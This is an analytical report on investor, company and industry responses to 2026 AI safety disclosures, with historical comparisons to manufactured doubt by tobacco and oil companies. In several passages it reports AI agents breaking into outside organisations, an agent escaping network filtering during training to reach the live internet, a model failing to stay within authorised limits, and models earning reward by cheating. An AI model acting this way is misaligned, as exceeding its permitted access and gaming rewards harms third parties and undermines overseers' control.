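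SoftBank fell as much as 13% on 14 September, its steepest drop since 17 July, according to Stanciuc. The July drop came the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, but OpenAI didn't admit responsibility until four days later, so the break-in probably had little to do with it. After the admission, SoftBank never fell as far as it did on 14 September. The news the weekend before the September drop was that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and that Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him.

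| Companies | Connection to AI | Reported move on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | Down as much as 13.2% |
| Kioxia | Memory chips | Down as much as 9.8% |
| Intel, AMD, Marvell | Chips | Down about 5–6% in early trading |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | Down about 5.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Down more than 2% before the American market opened |
| ServiceNow, Adobe, Workday | Software that AI agents might replace | Up |

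The figures come from NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Share Price Tanks 13%, Kioxia Falls 10%* and International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*. The rise in software shares is the most informative. Software companies benefit if AI improves more slowly, so investors seem to have believed, at least that morning, that a slowdown might happen. A general fear of AI catastrophe would presumably have hurt software shares too.

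SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which delayed SoftBank's chance to turn its stake into cash. On the same day, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank had borrowed another $11.87 billion to pay for its OpenAI investment, and some shareholders may have disliked the debt.

Some investors thought a slowdown would make it harder to finance hundreds of billions of dollars of AI infrastructure, according to Finance.ua's *Акції компаній, пов’язаних з ШІ, впали після закликів сповільнити розвиток технології*. Jim Reid, a Deutsche Bank analyst, doubted that companies would cut spending while their competitors carried on, but thought a larger share of it might go to safety and monitoring. The S&P 500 reached a record high on 6 October, about three weeks after the sell-off, so any general alarm was brief.

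AI shares had a much worse day on 20 November. The S&P 500 fell 3.7%, Nvidia fell 14%, and an index of chip companies fell 10.7%, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*. Investors worried that AI companies were overvalued and that the winners of the midterm elections would restrict data centres. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) also mentions tighter controls on chip exports, and a scandal involving Nvidia's co-founder had been pulling the company's shares down for weeks. None of these was a safety incident, so if the disclosures contributed at all, they did so by influencing voters.

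### Raising money after bad news

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because of how it behaved in safety tests. The next day Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That 64% increase spans a period that includes the Hugging Face break-in and several further admissions.

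A strong version of the restraint argument would need the disclosures to shut OpenAI out of the market, and they clearly didn't. But it would be wrong to conclude that the bad news helped, or even that it did no harm. Companies spend weeks preparing to raise money, so OpenAI had probably decided to seek $30 billion before the report about the shelved model. Seeking that much is also different from raising it, and OpenAI might have asked for more without the disclosures.

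Lenders were just as willing. SoftBank had wanted to borrow $10 billion for OpenAI, and about 20 banks committed $11.87 billion. They signed in the week before Amodei's essay, after the July and August disclosures. They may have charged more interest for the risk.

Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Less than four months earlier, it had admitted that its models had broken into three organisations.

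On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. The announcement came before the market opened, and the shares opened about 7% higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors absorb news quickly, the rest of the gain probably had another cause, possibly rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption. Experts dismissed some of the claims, but Reuters reported on 30 November that the company was planning an announcement on the subject.

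Closing prices only partly support The Business Times' description of the rise as a rebound after a slide the previous week. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% to $88.91 on their second day of trading, but they ended the following week slightly higher, at $91.88. The larger slide was from their first-day peak of $115.10, and they were still below that peak after the rise.

A proper event study is impossible here because Anthropic had only five full days of returns before the announcement, too few to estimate how its shares normally move with the market. The evidence shows at most that investors did not punish the delay. They may have considered six weeks a minor setback. According to The National, Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay, so investors also had no new harm to price in.

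### When the loss falls on the firm

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and tested whether investors demanded higher returns from shares that moved with each type of news. Only misinformation gave reliable results. The shares most exposed to it earned about half a percent a month more than the least exposed, after adjusting for the usual factors. Most of the peaks in misinformation news came from coverage of AI laws and policy, so investors seem to have been watching governments. Shen couldn't get a testable measure for failures of AI systems themselves, the category where the July break-in would belong.

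Shen's explanation is that diversified investors, who own shares in hundreds of companies, hardly notice when one of those companies has an accident, so the risk of an accident doesn't raise the return they demand. An accident still lowers the profits they expect from that company, as it did for Boeing. It also puts pressure on the company's managers and sends customers to its competitors. In AI, one developer could slow down while another gets its revenue. Anthropic launched a new model on the same day that OpenAI was reported to have shelved one.

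Shareholders have less reason to act on very large dangers than the potential damage would suggest. Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their own expected loss is at most $14 billion. If the model would otherwise raise the company's value by 2%, or $28 billion, they can still expect to gain from its release. They have even less reason to act on a risk of human extinction, because selling their shares wouldn't protect them when every other investment would be worthless too.

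A fund that owns the whole market has a better reason to object, since an AI agent that damages other companies damages the rest of the fund's portfolio. But the fund also expects AI to make those companies more profitable, and it can't stop a developer it doesn't own.

Investors are most likely to restrain a developer when courts, insurers or regulators make it pay for the harm it does to others. Nuclear utilities faced similar pressure after Three Mile Island. They set up a joint insurer and required its members to belong to the industry's new safety institute, so a careless operator risked losing its insurance. Congress had weakened this pressure in 1957 by capping the industry's liability for an accident, because private companies would not build reactors without a cap.

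Making developers pay would also give them a reason to hide problems. If Anthropic's voluntary admission in July had brought large claims for damages and a higher insurance premium, its shareholders might have preferred that the company stay quiet.

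## How AI companies and their employees responded to disclosures

Despite these reasons to stay quiet, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced by the end of August that they had stopped some of their work. The public learned of three more interruptions before December.

### Why a developer might slow down, or not

The simplest reason to slow down is fear of another incident. 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company hadn't used its existing tools for detecting a model's intentions in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because it had underestimated the model. A company that finds such a gap has reason to stop similar tests even if nobody outside knows. Disclosure gives it more reason, because a second break-in would look like negligence and a plaintiff could quote the company's own account of the first.

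Employees can also push for restraint by resigning or choosing a different employer. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill all humans. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

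A developer may also hope to shape the rules. If it has already adopted a safety measure, a law requiring that measure costs it little and may cost its rivals more. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) carried remarks by Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objecting that Amodei's proposals would write rules around companies with large legal teams and shut others out. A company that supports rules in public may still oppose them in private. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts.

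The main reason not to slow down is that rivals are close behind. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Dean Ball, who was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September, explained that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts four months, a six-week delay that rivals don't copy would remove about a third of it.

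In 2022, Anthropic held back the first Claude, partly to avoid starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. The race began anyway, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

### What stopped and what carried on

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of data, mostly text. In reinforcement learning, it improves by trial and error as the developer rewards good results. The interruptions of 2026 affected different parts of this work.

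| Interruption | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be critically capable at hacking | Smaller training runs, and Astra work that met new security rules |
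| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI had fixed a security gap and tested the fix | An agent had reached the live internet during training | Possibly work that involved no tools |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | No new date | The model's behaviour in safety tests | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, with some training still on hold on 31 August | Time to add monitoring and strengthen isolation after the July incidents | Other training |
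| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment, with no incident involved | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's first pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which was public, and to its next model Astra's performance on hacking tests, which only OpenAI knew about. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability. Its safety framework requires it to slow development at that level until it has the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained. So OpenAI would probably have had to slow Astra down even without the attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that no single event had been decisive.

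Still, OpenAI admitted that the August measures significantly delayed its research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the largest training run restarted on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after OpenAI announced the pause.

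OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI's own report attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, although the timing makes it look as if embarrassment over the disclosure was the cause. An agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web had found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause may have been much narrower than the headlines suggested, because "with tool-use"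 could apply to all three activities rather than only to inference.

In internal tests, the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to a Reuters summary of the Wall Street Journal's report of 28 September. OpenAI gave up an upgrade but kept its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

Anthropic revealed its August measures only on the last day of the month, after it had restarted outside testing and most of the training. In *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Dey judged Anthropic's approach narrower than OpenAI's. Anthropic had also found problems in more than 10% of its training exercises, including some that let a model earn its reward by cheating.

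Disclosure probably influenced Anthropic's response more than it influenced any of OpenAI's decisions, since OpenAI's admission prompted the review that uncovered Anthropic's three break-ins. Without that review, Anthropic might have kept running the same tests, at least until AISI told it about Mythos 5's behaviour. But some of the extra safety work had started earlier. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, starting in April (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

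The November delay is harder to connect to any disclosure. Amodei said Anthropic had acted "proactively" to hold itself to a higher standard. The company wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them would have the model. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and related work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

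*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and can't check the new one. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale on 26 October, five weeks before the essay made headlines. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

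A real delay can be too small to offset a speedup in the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. If Anthropic stopped for six weeks in a year, its average pace would still be 2 × 46/52, or about 1.8 times the old one. An outsider would see only acceleration, even though the company would have shown restraint.

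### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours.

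The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause later but didn't want one now. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so companies need a way to check that the others are slowing down too.

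Some people in the industry credited the letter with the August pauses. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether they were a "pacing the frontier success story". The letter seems to have played a smaller role, since OpenAI had accepted slower research in its 21 July post, before the letter appeared, and attributed the August pause to the break-in and to Astra. The idea of pacing also predates the break-in. Anthropic had argued in June that the world had no means of pacing AI that helps to build its successors. The disclosures may have helped the organisers gather signatures, and having so many senior staff on record probably made a pause easier to defend inside each company.

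### Amodei's proposals and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two main reasons for slowing down: AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. His text is therefore fairly good evidence that a disclosure changed what a chief executive was willing to argue in public, though he didn't ask anyone to stop training models.

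He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's alternative would not have prevented the July break-in, which involved an unreleased model in an internal test. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over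 safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was in effect claiming that companies can exercise restraint without coordinating.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and for powers to block a dangerous model. He also asked for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would give people time to study the new model and prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety research. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people",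 according to The Business Times.

### Whether rivals raced while OpenAI paused

If a pause encourages racing, rivals should speed up when a leader stops. Several rivals released models during OpenAI's two pauses. The dates below come from Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, ASCII.jp's *Anthropic announces 'Claude Sonnet 5.5'*, 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* and, for Opus 5.5, Tech Trenches.

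| Date (2026) | Developer | Release | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Some reinforcement learning paused, but not yet announced |
| 12 August | xAI | Grok 4.6 | The same |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | One training run stopped, two days after the incident |
| By 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Wider pause under way |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first | Wider pause under way |

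These dates don't show racing. Meta and xAI released their models before OpenAI announced its training pause on 18 August, so at most they could have been reacting to the break-in or to the 7 August statement about Astra. Google announced Argon five days after the September pause became public, which is too little time to train a frontier model. A company could race by cutting the final tests to launch sooner, but a release date alone can't show that. A planned date that moved, or a round of tests that a company dropped, would be much better evidence.

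OpenAI's rivals didn't join its pause. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. It then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while it was delaying its next pretraining run. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A rival that decided in August or September to start a bigger training run would probably not release the resulting model until 2027, so the autumn's releases can't rule out racing.

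### Promises kept and promises made

By early December, the companies said they had kept some of their promises to slow down. OpenAI said it had held its August pause, and Anthropic said it had stopped certain tests. METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the August pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

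The companies have only partly kept the promise about evaluators. They let evaluators in but, thezvi wrote, give them less access than employees because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Other commitments were still only promises. Anthropic said it would extend its delay if security and alignment weren't good enough by January, but Anthropic decides what is good enough. OpenAI was working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents, but Ball conceded in September that it didn't yet have one.

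Anthropic's weakening of its own pause pledge is a reason for doubt. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to hold back models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company changed the pledge so that it would no longer necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

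The disclosures can't have caused that change, which came a month before the Mythos leak. The change shows where Anthropic was heading without them, which makes the August pause a more impressive response to the incidents. But the competition that weakened the February pledge continues. In October Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reported. Another such delay could leave Anthropic without the lead that its policy now requires for a pause.

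## How industries cast doubt on disclosed dangers

A company that doesn't want to slow down can also try to persuade people that it has little reason to. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by an industry to make an established danger look uncertain. The tobacco companies are the best-documented example, because lawsuits forced them to release millions of internal documents. The comparison critics often draw between AI and tobacco companies fits only part of what happened in 2026.

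### Tobacco after 1953

In 1950, medical journals published strong statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Late in 1953, after researchers showed that cigarette tar gave mice tumours, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In January 1954 they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in newspaper advertisements across the country. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes what followed, using the industry's own papers.

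The tobacco companies began by paying for research. Much of it was respectable work on how cancer develops or on causes other than smoking, and it allowed them to tell the public that scientists were still looking for the answer. Some of it was closer to advertising. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes a Philip Morris memo requesting $6,000 for a report that would refute claims that Marlboro's marketing was aimed at children. A 2017 review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal found that 76% of those with industry-affiliated authors reached conclusions favourable to the industry, and none reached unfavourable ones (Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*).

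The companies also demanded a standard of proof that nobody could meet. They argued that statistics could not prove a cause and that more research was always necessary. Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, stated this aim in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product".

To keep the controversy alive, the tobacco industry needed people to see two sides. Its public relations staff pressed journalists for balance, and broadcasters were legally required to air contrasting views on controversial subjects. The industry was still using this approach decades after the scientific argument had ended. When the Institute of Medicine studied ways of making tobacco less harmful around 2000, it invited the companies to contribute. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, this cast health experts and the industry as opposing, legitimate sides in need of a mediator, which the industry encouraged.

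Companies sometimes also attacked the scientists who reported a danger. Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine, attacked a scientist whose research showed that the chemical disrupted the hormones of aquatic animals (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021, *The science of spin*). After new research on second-hand smoke made the news in 1991, the tobacco industry ran what Landman and Glantz (2009) called damage control.

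Finally, the industry blamed its customers. As the historian Allan Brandt notes in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), if nobody has proved that cigarettes are dangerous, smoking looks like a personal choice whose results are the smoker's responsibility. But a smoker can hardly be at fault for ignoring a danger that the manufacturer says is unproven.

The documents showed that the companies had known more about the danger than they admitted. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer. Outsiders learned about such papers much later, when someone leaked a few thousand pages to a tobacco researcher in 1994 and millions more became public under the 1998 settlement between the companies and the attorneys general of 46 states (Smith and McDaniel (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*).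 The settlement also dissolved three of the industry's research bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

Disclosure of the danger in 1950 led to rather little restraint for years. The leak of what the tobacco companies privately knew came only four years before a settlement that restricted them. The leak was not the only cause, since the states had begun suing at about the same time, but the documents made the companies much harder to defend.

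### Leaded petrol and fossil fuels

In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the lead compound that companies had started adding to petrol. Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose laboratory depended on industry money, argued that governments should wait for proof that lead harmed the public. For about the next forty years, the industry paid for most of the research on whether it did. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people had far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The United States began phasing lead out of petrol in the 1970s and finished in 1996.

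Exxon's scientists were forecasting global warming by the late 1970s, but the company publicly emphasised for years how uncertain climate science was. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the scientists' forecasts with later temperatures and found 63–83% of them accurate.

All three dangers caused harm slowly, and the evidence for them was statistical. Nobody could point to the cigarette that caused a tumour or the tank of petrol that lowered a child's test scores, so the companies always had some real uncertainty to exaggerate. An AI break-in is easier to trace, and Hugging Face had records of when the agent got in and what it did. But the dangers that AI researchers worry about most, such as losing control of a future system, are forecasts. Research in 2026 could not confirm them as thoroughly as scientists had confirmed the danger of smoking by the 1960s.

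### How well doubt works

False balance means giving two sides equal space when the evidence mostly supports one. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told people exactly how many members of an expert panel took each side on several issues. Some of them also read a comment from one expert on each side. Despite having the correct counts, they thought the experts agreed less than people who saw only the counts did, and were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

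Industry research can have a similar effect without anyone faking a result. Suppose independent scientists publish 20 studies and 18 find harm. An industry then pays for 20 more, designed so that none finds harm. A reader who doesn't know who paid sees that 18 of 40 studies, or 45%, found harm and concludes that scientists are about evenly split.

*Manufacturing doubt* (2018), by Yann Bramoullé and Caroline Orset, models citizens who mistakenly give industry evidence the same weight as independent science, and a government that does what seems best to those citizens. The industry pays to reassure citizens as long as the profit from weaker rules exceeds the cost. As scientists become more convinced of the harm, the industry at first spends more, because it has more concern to offset. Past a certain point, reassurance costs more than it is worth, and the industry abruptly stops. A campaign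 of doubt may therefore be largest when the evidence of harm is already good.

It's much harder to say how long doubt delays action. American cigarette sales fell in 1953 and 1954, then recovered, and sales per adult peaked in 1963. But nicotine is addictive, and companies were also marketing filter cigarettes as safer, so the recovery can't be due to the research committee alone. Fifty years passed between the refinery deaths and the phase-out of leaded petrol, but some of that delay would have happened anyway.

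Landman and Glantz estimate that Philip Morris delayed the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke by 2.5 years. The company did this with help from a congressman and with political and administrative tactics it called "sand in the gears". Obstructing an agency this way doesn't require convincing the public of anything. In AI, a delay that long would span several generations of models.

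The Bramoullé and Orset model fits AI rather poorly, because it assumes that a government follows public opinion. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast both before and after the July disclosures, and Congress still passed nothing. An AI company can avoid regulation without changing the minds of 200 million adults if a few dozen legislators are willing to let a bill sit in committee.

### Similar arguments in AI

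Goldberg and Vandenberg compared five groups: the tobacco industry, the coal industry, the sugar industry, Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute together with other scientists who played down climate change. They listed 28 tactics and found that all five groups used five of them: attacking study design, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated language and influencing government.

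The list is a good guide to what to look for, but a poor test of whether a company is being deceptive. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose their cases because the deception was already well documented, and they had no honest industry for comparison. Honest companies also criticise weak studies, hire experts and lobby. Of the five tactics, only misrepresenting data is dishonest in itself, so finding the other four in an AI company is little evidence of deception.

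**Misconfiguration.** Blaming another cause was a tactic in four of the five cases, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its contractor for its three break-ins. The best defense of this explanation is that it appears to be true and relevant. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, so a model could reasonably have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise. A developer can also fix a mistake in the setup.

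Describing all the summer's events as configuration errors would be misleading, because OpenAI's models found their own way out of an isolated environment and AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Anthropic didn't describe them that way, and it had looked for the incidents itself, which is the opposite of what the tobacco companies did with their internal research.

By the time Trump called AI danger a "hoax" in September, his administration had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and then introduced a security review of advanced models. Those decisions are hard to reconcile with a belief that the danger is imaginary.

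Other sceptics deserve more credit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent general AI a distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". He may be mistaken, and his old firm has invested heavily in AI, but plenty of people with no such financial interest also doubt that general AI is close. Disagreeing about a forecast is ordinary scientific argument, and it would become manufactured doubt only if the sceptic privately believed the forecast.

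*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that the heads of Google and OpenAI could cement their companies' position by asking for regulation, because smaller firms find rules more expensive to follow. Brivael Le Pogam made much the same complaint about Amodei's proposals in 2026.

The complaint has some force, because a licence or a long audit is a nuisance to a company worth a trillion dollars but might put a start-up out of business. The effect depends on how a law is written, though. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to the largest developers, so most of the cost would fall on the companies accused of wanting it. A company's motive also doesn't determine whether its warning is true. Hugging Face, for example, had a break-in whether or not Anthropic would profit from new rules.

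AI lobbying had grown a great deal before any of the 2026 disclosures. *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 1,332 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. Many of them represented hospitals, banks and media companies, whose interests may be quite different from an AI developer's. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each set new highs in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026). The Mythos leak came five days before that quarter ended, so it can't have caused much of the increase.

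In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Transformer reports that it raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development. OpenAI also bought TBPN, a technology talk show, to help shape the public story about AI, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

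Lobbying is legal, and safety groups do it too. Anthropic has lobbied for transparency standards and for government capacity to test models, although a critic noted in *AI companies' policy advocacy* (2025) that its recommendations at the time included no real regulation. Total spending therefore measures how much the companies care about policy, but it is little evidence of which policies they are lobbying for.

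### Using competition with China against safety rules

Some people argue that even if a rule on AI is sensible, America can't risk adopting it until it has won the race against China. This is the closest AI equivalent of the tobacco industry's demand for certainty, because it can postpone any rule indefinitely.

The main study of how companies invoke competition with China is a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth author, who summarised it in Transformer in 2026 before its publication. They trace the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests, because it would "let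 China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has used the same reasoning against state laws. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his veto message mainly objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence that the website influenced him. The paper is better evidence that companies use the argument than that it works.

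Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles about AI regulation for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and found 249 instances of tactics by which companies can gain influence over their regulators. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and then appeals to the national interest, including the AI race.

These counts depend heavily on which articles the team read and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the team's own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Before discussing their differences, the two readers of each article had identified exactly the same tactics in only 21 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they can't show what effect the tactics had. A developer could also be counted either for playing down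 a danger or for hyping its own product, because their list of tactics includes both.

The best reply to the charge is that the competition is real. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) cites a Commerce Department analysis that put a leading Chinese model only about eight months behind the American frontier. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe America should keep its lead. Many of them also want export controls on chips, which cost American chip makers money, so the argument isn't always convenient for industry.

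*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that Americans and their associates "almost entirely" constructed the story of a China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. Beijing's main AI strategy is about spreading the technology through the economy and doesn't mention superintelligence. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Chinese models may still be catching up, because a country can compete hard without aiming at superintelligence. But in that case, the claim that America could lose its future by taking a few months for safety testing would be wrong.

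The argument also gives companies a way to discredit people who warn about AI. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, the head of the American Edge Project accused lawmakers like him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Some such propaganda does exist. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, from the conservative think tank AEI, describes Chinese users of OpenAI's platform who generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. But data centres can raise electricity prices regardless of who complains about them, and fake comments don't show that the real critics are working for Beijing.

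### Telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt

Goldberg and Vandenberg's definition requires deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts. So it matters whether the danger is established or is a forecast about which informed people disagree, and whether the organisation's private assessment matches what it tells the public.

| Public claim | What is known of the private view | Manufactured doubt? |
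|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies: nobody has proved that smoking causes cancer | A company chemist found in 1953 that the studies tended to confirm it | Yes |
| Exxon: climate science is too uncertain to act on | Its own scientists' forecasts were mostly accurate | Yes |
| Anthropic: a misunderstanding gave its models internet access | No document contradicts it, and the company found and published the incidents itself | No sign of it |
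| Krishnan: general AI is not imminent | Unknown, and the claim is a forecast | No evidence for it |
| Companies: safety rules would hand China the lead | Mostly unknown, though some advocates are clearly sincere | Possible in individual cases |

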